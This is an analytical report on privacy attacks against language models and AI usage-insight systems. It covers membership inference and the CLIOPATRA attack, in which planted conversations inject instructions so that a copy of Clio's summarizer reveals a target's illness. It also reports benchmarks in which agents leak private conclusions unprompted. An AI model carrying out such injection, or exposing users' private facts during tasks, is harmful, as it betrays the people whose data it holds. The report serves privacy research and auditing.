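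### How sure a positive result makes the attacker

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but the precision of the guesses also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If that share is π,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take the result of Mao and colleagues, 10% and 0.1%, and suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a member. Among a million candidates there are 1,000 members, of whom the test flags 100. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 outsiders. Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged people are members, so the attacker can be about 9% sure of any one of them. If half the candidates are members, the test flags 50,000 members and 500 outsiders, and the attacker can be 99% sure.

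In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds that the person's data was included by 100, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit this factor to 2.72.

The test is therefore of little use to someone screening strangers, but it could make an employer nearly certain whether a particular employee answered a confidential survey if the employer already knows that half the staff did. Agents could help an attacker without improving the test. If an agent finds an old post in which the target mentions signing up for a study, the attacker starts from a much higher probability, and a test result that would otherwise have been weak evidence becomes convincing.

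The calculation also shows why researchers report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. A test that catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 30% of outsiders would have a respectable AUC, but a positive result would only double the odds that a person is a member.

### Tests that detect a shared condition

Most studies worth attacking are about people who share a trait, which makes a positive result harder to interpret. *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics* (Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge, 2026) uses blood measurements of 466 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, from 1,049 people, most of whom had one of 19 diseases. For each disease, the paper calculates the averages and standard deviations that a study of those patients might publish, then does the same for random groups of equal size. It applies Homer's test and a likelihood-ratio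 test, which compares how probable the target's values are under the group's statistics and under the population's.

The likelihood-ratio test did better on patient groups than on random groups for all 19 diseases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 28 percentage points more members on average in the patient groups. It identified 91% of a group of 45 people with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with 20% of a random group of 45. If the tests responded only to each person's own contribution, they should do equally well on both kinds of group.

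Berrang and colleagues then removed 16 of 65 prostate cancer patients and recalculated the averages from the other 49. The 16 removed patients still scored like members, which showed that the test was mostly detecting the disease.

They also proved a limit on the accuracy of any such test. If a target is equally likely to be a member or an outsider, the test gives the wrong answer with a probability of at least

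½ × (1 − √(A + B)), where A = (d/4) × ln(n/(n − 1)) and B = ¼ × Σ δ_j²/σ_j².

A is close to d/4n, so it shrinks as the group grows. B depends on how far the disease shifts each average (δ_j) relative to how much people normally vary (σ_j), and doesn't change with group size. For 65 people and no disease effect, any test is wrong at least 40% of the time with 10 attributes and at least 19% with 100. In a large group of patients, B can be much larger than A, and high accuracy is then only weak evidence that the test detects who took part.

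Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy violation. Berrang and colleagues consider an attacker's ability to detect someone's disease a genuine concern. In their survey, Dwork and colleagues do not count an inference as an attack if it would work without the target's data, as it did for the 16 patients. The patients would still be exposed as ill, but the published success rates overstate how much a person risks by joining a study.

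The attacker also needs up-to-date information. In a second dataset, 26 lung cancer patients gave blood samples several times. When the attacker's sample came from a later date than the one in the study, the AUC of the likelihood-ratio test fell to 0.557, barely above guessing. With daily activity records from Fitbit trackers, accuracy started lower, at 0.75, and declined more gradually. People also discuss different things with a chatbot from month to month, so old posts may be weak evidence about a recent conversation.

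### Training data

For language models, membership can mean that a person's text is in the training data, in the prompt, or in a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that a system searches before it answers.

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it was trained on. The simplest test flags any text that the model gives a high probability, but it also flags text that is merely easy to predict. Better tests subtract the probability assigned by a reference model that never trained on the text.

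Early results looked strong because of how researchers chose their outsiders. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as outsiders. The two sets differ in topic and vocabulary, so a test can separate them without detecting any effect of training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an earlier team trained a classifier on word counts alone, without access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that attacks on pretrained models barely beat guessing without such differences.

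*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by using the random order in which a model reads its training data. It takes a saved copy of the model from partway through training and treats the text before that point as members and the text after it as outsiders. Word-counting classifiers cannot tell these sets apart. Wang and colleagues ran six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and these also failed to separate the sets, with no AUC significantly above 0.5.

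Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested more compute-intensive attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. By training many reference models, they beat guessing on models of up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, adding their own documents. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it provided a nearly perfect reference model, which no real attacker would have.

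One exposure was rarely enough to identify a document. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the AUC was 0.767, but the test caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, its precision would be 0.8% if 0.2% of the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 79% if half were. Without a reference model, every attack had an AUC within 0.07 of chance (0.5).

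Some people's text is much more exposed than these averages suggest:

- Short posts. The test caught 52% of posts from the question site StackExchange when Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for them, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.
- Repeated text. When the model saw a scientific paper eight times, the test caught 79%, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs.
- Collections. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. This could matter to somebody whose whole blog went into the training data, but the attacker would also need 13 comparable documents that the model had not seen.

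Training on some scientific papers also raised the log probability of other papers that the model had never seen by 0.042 per token. Including a paper in the training data itself added only 0.023. As with the prostate cancer patients, an attacker without well-matched outsiders for comparison could mistake resemblance to the data for inclusion in it.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, leaves much stronger traces because the model is often trained on each text several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tests only the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text raises the probability of the correct word even where the model still gets it wrong, so the test compares the total rise in these probabilities since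 before fine-tuning with the total fall. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned with three passes over Wikipedia text, the test identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 1% and 14.0% at 0.1%.

The fine-tuning method strongly affects how many members a test catches. On news articles, Ilić and colleagues caught 82.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when the developer had updated all of GPT-2's weights. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, they caught 1.5%. For the larger Llama-2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A company that fine-tunes a model on private chats and releases it could therefore expose individual users, even if it never publishes their text. These models are all very small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may retain more.

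### Retrieval stores and prompts

A document in a retrieval store affects the system's answers directly, without changing the model's weights. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the system tends to answer questions about a document more accurately and consistently if the store contains it. An attacker who has a copy of the document can ask about details that nobody could guess and check whether the answers are correct. *E-MIA* (2026) makes such questions into a kind of exam, and *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents an attack that needs only five questions and no substitute model to calibrate it.

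The attacker must already have some of the target's text, so these attacks can confirm a suspicion about a particular person but can't identify people the attacker doesn't know about. Confirmation can still be harmful. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) gives the example of a medical tool for one disease. Anyone who can show that the tool contains a patient's clinical notes has learned that patient's diagnosis.

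Some services place similar worked examples in the prompt to help the model answer. Each example consists of a text, a question and the correct answer. To test whether a particular text is among them, a simple attack sends its question with only the first few words of the text, then with progressively longer openings. A model without the full text should reply that it lacks the information. If it answers correctly from a short fragment, the full text is probably in its prompt, so the attack gives the most weight to answers from the shortest fragments.

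Choosing examples by similarity makes this much easier. If a service picked four examples at random from 10,000, the target's document would appear in about one prompt in 2,500. A service that looks for the closest match will usually find the document, even if the attacker has only a paraphrase. In many of their tests, Kulkarni and colleagues beat three earlier attacks with a few fragments. An existing defense that combines answers from several prompts substantially reduced the leakage from the simpler attack.

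The model that writes a cluster summary has 50 sampled private facets in its prompt, but a reader of the published summary cannot question that model. To test whether a target's conversation was included, a researcher would have to run the pipeline repeatedly with and without it and compare the resulting text. The paper on Urania, an insights system built on differential privacy, reports a membership-style test.

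## Laboratory attacks on summaries written by language models

Anyone with a chatbot account can add to the conversations that an insights system processes. Annamalai and colleagues exploited this in their attack, CLIOPATRA. They ran it on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system, and reported the weakness to the company. They say the membership-style test in the Urania paper mostly failed against Clio.

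### How CLIOPATRA works

The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn an illness that the target mentioned to the chatbot. She sends the chatbot many conversations about a patient who fits that description. Clio groups facets by meaning, so these planted conversations tend to land in the same cluster as the target's. They also contain instructions to the pipeline's models (prompt injection) that lead the summarizing model to mention the patient's medical history. The planted text does not name the illness, so an illness in the summary should come from the target's chat.

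The minimum cluster size helps the attacker. In the experiments, the minimum was 50 conversations and the attacker planted 49. If the target's chat joins them, Clio publishes a summary; otherwise it usually withholds the cluster. The minimum is meant to hide each person among many others, but here the attacker wrote all the other conversations. Because publication usually depends on the target's chat, the summary counts as a disclosure about an individual under the leave-one-out test.

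To avoid exposing real people, Annamalai and colleagues invented their targets. They took ages, genders, symptoms and diseases from a synthetic database of patient records that covers 47 diseases, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn 100 of these profiles into realistic messages. In one, a user asks about a 47-year-old father with a history of lung cancer who has trouble breathing. For each run, they mixed one target's chat and the planted chats into 1,000 real chats from WildChat. They ran the pipeline with four families of models, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Claude. Anthropic had retired the model that wrote Clio's original summaries, so the Claude version paired Haiku 3, for facets, with the newer Sonnet 4.5.

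### How often it worked

A detail can reach the summary only if the facet includes it. Despite instructions to remove personal details, Claude Haiku 3 kept the illness in 49% of the facets, the gender in 53%, the symptoms in 27% and the age in 22%. The small Qwen model kept the illness in 73% and the symptoms in 92%.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker searches the published summaries for the details they already know, then for the name of one of the 47 diseases. If the search finds nothing, the attacker guesses from the target's age, gender and symptom. This gave the right illness for 34% to 71% of targets, depending on the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right for 22% when it guessed from the same three facts without any summaries. In a second version, the attacker makes no guess when the search finds nothing.

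| Models in the pipeline | Illness survives in facet | Planted chats share target's cluster | Right answers, with guessing | Answers given, with abstention | Precision, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 39% | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 51% | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack extracts the medical history from up to 65% of chats with nearly 100% precision. The 65% figure comes from the Qwen version. Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude, and with Claude models the attack succeeded on 17% of targets under the same conditions. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how exposed Anthropic's users are.

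About half of the attack's 34% success rate on the Claude version came from guessing, since the attacker got only 17 of the 100 illnesses from summaries. A model guessing without summaries would have got about 4 of those 17 right anyway, so the summaries revealed roughly 13 illnesses that the attacker would otherwise have missed. Summaries add less when the guesser is better. When Annamalai and colleagues showed the guessing model one example of each disease, its success rate rose from 22% to 36%. The attack's success rate on the Claude version rose from 34% to 44%, so the advantage from using summaries fell from 12 percentage points to 8.

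A word search misses anything a summary rephrases, such as pyelonephritis written as "kidney infection". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the summaries instead, it named the right illness for 39% of targets with the Claude pipeline and 81% with the Qwen pipeline.

The table also suggests that Clio's protection comes mainly from the facet and clustering steps, and that the summarizing model usually disclosed an illness that got through both. If survival in the facet and landing in the right cluster were independent, both would happen for about 65% of targets with Qwen, 18% with Gemma, 27% with Llama and 21% with Claude. These figures are close to the shares of targets for which the attacker found an answer.

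A second test ruled out lucky guesses. The targets were 100 requests to build an app, each with a random 24-character API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. Nobody could guess such a key, so any key the attacker recovered must have come from the target's chat. The attacker knew the type of app and the company's name. With Claude models, she recovered the key in 56% of cases, and in the other 44% the key was missing from the facet. However, the requests all followed one template, which asked the chatbot to reproduce the key unchanged, and this may have made the key more likely to appear in the facet.

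### The model-based privacy check

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final privacy check out of these runs and tested it separately on 163 summaries from which an attacker who knew five symptoms had extracted the illness. A model from the same family as the pipeline graded each summary, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither gave any summary a failing grade, and 57.7% received a 5, the best possible. The graders' reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender are common facts, and that the conditions were generic.

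Tamkin and colleagues had found the grader highly accurate. Both results can be true because the grader is given only the text. A summary about a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble and a history of lung cancer fits thousands of people, so it should probably pass on the grader's scale. The text doesn't show that a reader already knows whom it describes, or that she wrote 49 of the 50 conversations. A more capable grader would lack the same information, which may be why Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the smaller models.

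Annamalai and colleagues argue convincingly that Clio's promise of privacy covers ages and diseases, even though its instructions mention identifiers such as names and phone numbers. They say that these identifiers are only examples, and that Tamkin and colleagues claim to preserve privacy in a much broader sense. A patient can still be harmed if an acquaintance learns of his illness from a summary that omits his name.

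Human reviewers might still notice a published summary that describes a single patient. In another variant, the team disguised the summaries to look unremarkable. The target's age, gender or symptoms then appeared in at most 15% of them, down from 100%. With Claude models, the disguise barely hindered the attacker, who abstained on 75% of targets instead of 74%. With Gemma, abstention rose from 63% to 87%.

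### What synthetic targets and small pools can show

The attack exposed far fewer people as the pool of chats grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker abstained on 74% of targets in a pool of 1,000 chats, 92% in a pool of 10,000 and 98% in a pool of 100,000. The team kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so the smallest pool had about 20 clusters and the largest about 2,000. Chats therefore had to be much more alike to share a cluster in the largest pool than in the smallest, where two medical chats could end up together even if they had little else in common.

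Each tenfold increase in the pool cut the number of exposed targets by a factor of three or four. If that trend continued, a pool of a million chats would expose fewer than one target in 100. An experiment with 100 targets is too small to measure a rate that low. Anthropic's published studies have used samples of about 250,000 to a million chats.

Planting more chats does not solve the attacker's problem. In the pool of 100,000, raising the number of planted chats from 49 to 1,000 increased the share of targets that joined the planted cluster from 5% to 9% with Claude models. But the summarizing model receives only 50 facets from each cluster, so the target's would be among them about one time in 20. Together, these figures imply that the attack would succeed on roughly one target in 200.

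A real study also analyzes only a sample of conversations. If it samples one in 100, the target's chat has a 1% chance of inclusion no matter how many chats the attacker plants, and the attacker must plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample. Anthropic considers planting that many chats impractical, but Annamalai and colleagues disagree.

They also argue that small pools are a fair test, because a system that fails on thousands of chats gives no reason to trust its design on millions. They add that exposing even 2% of users is a serious breach. They are right about the design. Clio's case for safety was that several imperfect filters in a row would rarely all fail on the same chat, and an attacker made them all fail for 17 of 100 targets. These failures refute any claim that such a leak cannot happen, but they don't show how often it happens.

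The high precision is uncertain because it rests on few answers. Seventeen right answers out of 17 are statistically compatible with a true precision of about 84%, and the 100% at 100,000 chats is based on two targets. Small pools also contain few people who resemble the target. A million chats may include several about 47-year-old men with breathing trouble, and if one of those ended up in the planted cluster, the attacker would attribute a stranger's illness to her target. In the larger pools, the only attacker tested knew five symptoms, which makes such mistakes less likely than if she knew only one.

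Researchers know the truth about invented targets, so they can score every answer. However, the model that wrote the messages had to mention age, gender, symptoms and medical history in each one. Some real medical chats in WildChat are just as detailed, but many people leave out one or more of these facts. The 17% therefore applies only to people who typed all of this into a chatbot and whose chat is in the pool, who are a small fraction of users.

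The team did not attack any other company's system either. They argue that Microsoft's, OpenAI's and Google's systems are open to the same kind of manipulation, since the companies' privacy analyses do not mention planted text. OpenAI's system assigns chats to fixed categories, so it has no free-text summary in which an illness could appear. It publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, but planted chats could make a small group look large enough to publish.

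### Harmless answers that add up

In other experiments, the attacker plants nothing and only combines outputs that are harmless on their own. In one example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, an attacker questions three agents about a shop's customers.

1. The first agent matches customer numbers to names, so the attacker learns which number belongs to John.
2. The second lists purchases by customer number. John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit.
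3. The third holds insurance claims, which show no diagnosed heart condition.

The attacker concludes that John is checking himself for undiagnosed heart trouble. This counts as correct in the experiment because whoever wrote the scenario made it true. A real person might have bought both items for his mother. Invented scenarios can measure whether an attacker reaches the intended conclusion, but not how often such conclusions are wrong about real people.

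The experiment used 119 scenarios, some with sensitive conclusions and others with harmless ones that required combining information in the same way. The attacker was the open model Qwen3-32B, which was given a correct plan of which agent to ask for what. The paper therefore describes its results as close to an upper bound. This holds only for the planning, because Qwen3-32B is weak by the standards of late 2026 and a stronger model might infer more from the same answers.

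The table shows how often the agents kept the attacker from the sensitive conclusion, followed by how often they still allowed the harmless one.

| What the agents do before answering | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about their own data only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Infer what the questioner is after | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Share their question histories and vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

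In the voting method, a single agent's objection blocks the answer. This stops most attacks without increasing refusals of harmless requests, but it works by pooling everything one questioner has asked. Two people who divided the questions between them, like the managers who wanted to know about Tom, might get past it, though the experiment did not test this.

An agent that checks only its own answer may be unable to detect a privacy risk. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives an example equivalent to the following. One agent publishes a coin flip as 1 for heads or 0 for tails. A second agent publishes whether John's diagnosis, also recorded as 1 or 0, differs from the coin flip. Each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not John is ill, so neither reveals anything about him on its own, but together they reveal his diagnosis with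 certainty. If both agents add enough randomness to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, each reports the wrong value 27% of the time, but the pair still gives the right diagnosis 61% of the time.

Liu and Li also estimate how many sources an attacker needs to identify somebody. If each source gives one noisy yes-or-no answer about the same person, again with ε = 1, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the attacker needs at least 125 sources, and their theorem implies that about 250 are enough. This assumes that the noise in each answer is independent and that the attacker knows all the answers concern the same person. Published cluster summaries do not show which of them concern the same person.

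*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that, when agents work in a chain, limiting what each one leaks does not limit the total leakage to the same degree. A survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), describes leaks that come from combining information as the kind that controls on single steps address least.

### Leaks without an attacker

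An agent can also combine the pieces by itself while doing an ordinary task. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare his weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in his bank statement and a matching lunch in his calendar. His contacts list the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and his search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant then mentions in the report, which goes to his manager, that he may be looking for another job.

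They built 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind and tested six models on them. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little. Among four models that could reason before answering, the best instruction lowered the rate from 81.4% to 69.8%.

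These rates are high partly by design. Qiao and colleagues built each task backwards from a secret conclusion, so that every source the task required also contained part of the secret. They say that the benchmark does not estimate how often such leaks occur in practice. Some of the secrets also seem unimportant. In one published task, the model fails if it reveals that a person's network records contain "packet addressing signals". The results are evidence that models rarely check whether a conclusion belongs in the answer, but they are weaker evidence that nine in ten real reports would expose somebody.

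An agent's web searches can also reveal private material. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's internal files and the web. An observer, also a language model, saw only the searches. In one example, an agent searches twice for how much online traffic to Lee's Market, a grocer, grew in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in an internal file and includes that number in its next search because the next question depends on it. The observer can combine the three searches to infer that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%.

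When a small Qwen model did the tasks, the observer learned at least part of a secret in 34.0% of them. Training the model only to succeed at the tasks raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. When Gurung and colleagues also penalized leaks during training, the rate fell to 6.5% and the model solved nearly as many tasks. It had learned to name the company less often, in 16.8% of its searches compared with 42.9% before training.

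The measured leak rate depends on the observer and judge. On a set of 100 tasks, the untrained model leaked in 38.3% according to the usual observer and judge, and in 52.0% when Claude Opus 4.7 took over both roles. The secrets belonged to three fictional companies, and none was about a private individual. But an agent that studies confidential interviews and looks things up as it works could expose a participant in the same way, even if its final summary were safe.

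Adding agents can change who receives a private fact without much changing how often it leaks. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents, in which one agent had legitimate access to a private fact. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the share of cases in which the fact reached an agent added in larger arrangements rose from zero to as much as 52.2%. Leakage varied far more with the software used to coordinate the agents, by a factor of 150, so a rate measured in one laboratory setup may not hold in another.

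## Audits of aggregate data released by AI companies

CLIOPATRA tested its attack on fictional targets, using a copy of Anthropic's pipeline. Finding out whether a real release exposes real people requires attacking one. In 2026, Anthropic invited privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack data that it was about to publish.

### The Anthropic Insights pilot

The data came from a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. One was the Stanford laboratory that produced the study by Shao and colleagues. A second group, at Oxford, is studying how people feel while they use Claude. The third, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time coding agents save. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

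Each group wrote the questions that Claude would answer about every conversation and tested them on WildChat, where the researchers could check the answers against the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, a programming agent, and the others came from the ordinary chatbot. All were from individual accounts, because the pilot excluded business customers. The outside researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations.

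Anthropic's staff read every cluster before sharing it. They altered or removed 1.9% of the clusters with written descriptions in Stanford's results, 3.3% in Oxford's and 1.8% in METR's. Anthropic says it held back descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, so these figures don't measure privacy failures. Reading descriptions one at a time would miss a record that emerges only when someone subtracts one table from another. Anthropic has published the outputs as its partners received them, so anyone can search them for leaks.

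### The audit by Imperial College London

The Imperial team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if needed. According to Anthropic, the team could not re-identify any user or find any other violation of the company's privacy rules.

The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same programming tool, the description of their cluster can include phrases unique to that tool. Anthropic does not count this as a violation, because the team could not connect the project to an identifiable user. It thinks the same method is very unlikely to expose a private tool, since many unrelated people would have to be using that tool.

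That is reasonable for popular software, but a minimum cluster size doesn't ensure that the accounts in a cluster belong to unrelated people. If the minimum were 50 accounts, 60 employees of one company who used an internal tool through their personal Claude accounts could fill a cluster by themselves, and its description might reveal what the company was building. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which would make this less likely. It also plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions so that they copy distinctive wording less often, and to try the Imperial team's method on future releases.

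### What counted as a violation

Anthropic gave the team a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers and harms a system should withstand. It lists four harms:

- Identity linkage: connecting an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it, such as their bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure: learning a sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness.
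- Small-group disclosure: learning something sensitive about the members of a small, identifiable group, such as one congregation.
- Organizational disclosure: connecting an identifiable organization to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

The attacker can use public information and her own conversations with Claude. She also knows each study's questions and sample size, and how the pipeline works, including prompts much like the current ones. Anthropic does not rely on keeping any of this secret.

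The list of harms excludes findings about large anonymous populations, findings that embarrass Anthropic, and attempts to skew a study's results. It also excludes recovering suppressed counts, so the reader who uses subtraction to find the one conversation with high frustration causes harm only if she connects it to someone. Anthropic revised the threat model after the Imperial team received it, and the published version gives the open-source project as another example of something that is not a harm in itself.

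Anthropic also argues that combining several studies would not help an attacker much, because each one draws its own random sample. This is probably right for the data released so far, because although a heavy user could appear in both the Stanford and Oxford samples, the clusters do not show which conversations have the same author.

### The regulators' tests

Anthropic borrowed its criteria from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and its attacker from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria for anonymous data:

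- No record isolation: every combination of attributes in the data fits more than one person.
- No linkage: nobody can connect the data to other records of the same person.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data, not on general knowledge. One way to check this is to produce the release again without the person's record and see if the conclusion still follows, which is the test of leaving one person out.

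Data that meets all three is anonymous, and EU data protection law does not apply to it. If the data fails one, the publisher must analyze further whether anyone is identifiable. The risk must be insignificant for every person in the dataset, though it need not be zero. If even one person is exposed, the whole dataset is personal data unless the publisher handles that person's data separately. The July 2026 text is a draft that was open for comment until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

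The EDPB gives an example of subtraction much like Anthropic's. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 a year in total, and five of them are in a team that costs €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. A recovered record such as "Norway, bankruptcy, high frustration" seems to fail the first criterion, because only one conversation has that combination. Anthropic can still argue that nobody could identify the person behind it. But a failure requires further analysis under the guidelines, so Anthropic would need to make that argument for each record a reader could recover, instead of setting aside all suppressed counts at once.

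The British test assumes a "motivated intruder", whom Anthropic describes as a competent person who wants to re-identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. The intruder does not know what only a friend would know. The EDPB's longer list of possible attackers includes partners, friends, colleagues, neighbors, investigative journalists and intelligence agencies. In one EDPB example, a research institute that keeps a table of medical data on secure servers may reasonably assume that people who know the patients will never see it. Anthropic cannot assume this about files that anyone can download. The audit therefore applied the EDPB's criteria with a weaker attacker than the EDPB considers, so passing it does not show that the release meets the EDPB's standard.

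### What the team's failure to identify anyone establishes

A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the attackers would probably have succeeded if there had been something to find. Stanford's data alone contained 891 clusters. One person working eight hours a day for ten days would have had about five minutes for each, and $1,000 comes to $1.12 per cluster. That is enough to have a model read everything and look up whatever seems distinctive, but not enough to investigate hundreds of possible people for every cluster.

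The audit also could not measure how much the team missed, because nobody gave them targets whose conversations were known to be in the data. Anthropic could measure this by adding volunteers' conversations to a sample and asking auditors to find them. If the auditors failed with all 100 volunteers, they could be 95% confident that their success rate on similar people was below 3%. But 3% of 250,000 conversations is 7,500. Showing this way that the rate was below one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 volunteers. Auditing alone therefore cannot establish that the risk is insignificant for every person in a large release.

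The audit makes it unlikely that these files contain an obvious mistake, such as a description that leads to a particular person after a short web search. It provides less reassurance about future releases. Anthropic's staff had already reviewed the clusters that the Imperial team attacked, and the company found the pilot slow and resource-intensive to run. If Anthropic expands the program and its staff spend less time on each cluster, the result may not hold.

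### How agents change what an attacker can reasonably do

Under EU law, data is personal if someone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". A method does not count if it is impossible, if the law effectively prevents it, or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. A contractual ban alone does not rule out a method. The EDPB also counts methods that an attacker could pay somebody else to carry out, such as when a company lacks the skills to re-identify people in a dataset but could easily hire a firm to do it. An agent that anyone can rent should count for the same reason.

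The EDPB expects agents to reduce the cost of known attacks and the time needed to gather information from many public sources. Suppose a cluster about bankruptcy could be narrowed to 1,000 small business owners, and an investigator paid $40 an hour takes two hours to check one person's public posts. Checking all of them would cost $80,000, which a court might well consider disproportionate. If an agent could do it for a dollar a person, the total would be $1,000, the same as the audit's initial budget. The cluster could then stop being anonymous even though its text hadn't changed. The EDPB recommends reassessing the risk periodically for this reason, but a company cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

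If a description fits 50,000 people and the target has never posted anything relevant, an agent that searches longer will still produce either no answer or a wrong one. The EDPB does not consider a method effective if the attacker cannot tell which of its answers to believe. It gives the example of an attack that infers salaries across a large organization but is right about only one employee, without the attacker knowing which one. An agent that abstains when the evidence is weak is therefore a greater legal and practical threat than one that always names somebody, even if it names fewer people correctly.

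### The dispute over planted conversations

Anthropic did not ask the Imperial team to test an attack like CLIOPATRA, and the team could not have done so because sampling had ended before the audit began. The company considers planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass automated and human review.

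Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gives people outside Anthropic a motive and the means for an attack. Publication lets an attacker see the results, and a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance could know the study's design in advance. They add that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude huge numbers of conversations, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wants to expand the program, and Peter Kairouz, a co-author of CLIOPATRA, works at Google and helped develop Urania, a rival design.

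Annamalai and colleagues are right that secrecy offers little protection against an insider. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to extract private information through the study's questions. It says it would notice this when it tried the questions on WildChat. That check would not catch a researcher who submits an innocent question and tells a friend what to plant, because the friend's conversations would not be in WildChat. The period a study covers may not be hard to guess either. METR's window, for example, was chosen to straddle the release of a new Claude model.

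Anthropic's argument about sampling is much stronger. An attacker with automated accounts can plant extra conversations to make up for those the sample misses, but if a study samples one conversation in 100, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of inclusion however many she plants. A sampled conversation must also join the planted cluster, and only 5% of targets did so in CLIOPATRA's largest test with Claude models. Together, these figures give her about a one in 2,000 chance of getting the target's conversation into that cluster, and probably less in a pool of 250,000.

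The risk is higher for people who return to the same subject. A patient who described his illness in 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. If each conversation independently had the same chance of joining the planted cluster, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise to about one in 20, and it would rise further with each new study for which she planted conversations. Anthropic's argument is convincing for most users in a single study, but less convincing for frequent users if the company runs many studies.

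A higher minimum cluster size would help because the attacker would need more accounts and the target's facet would be less likely to reach the model that writes the description. If that model still received 50 facets from each cluster, the target's would be among them only a quarter of the time in a cluster of 200. Human review is less dependable, because CLIOPATRA's disguised summaries look like ordinary requests and a reviewer would not know whom the attacker was targeting.

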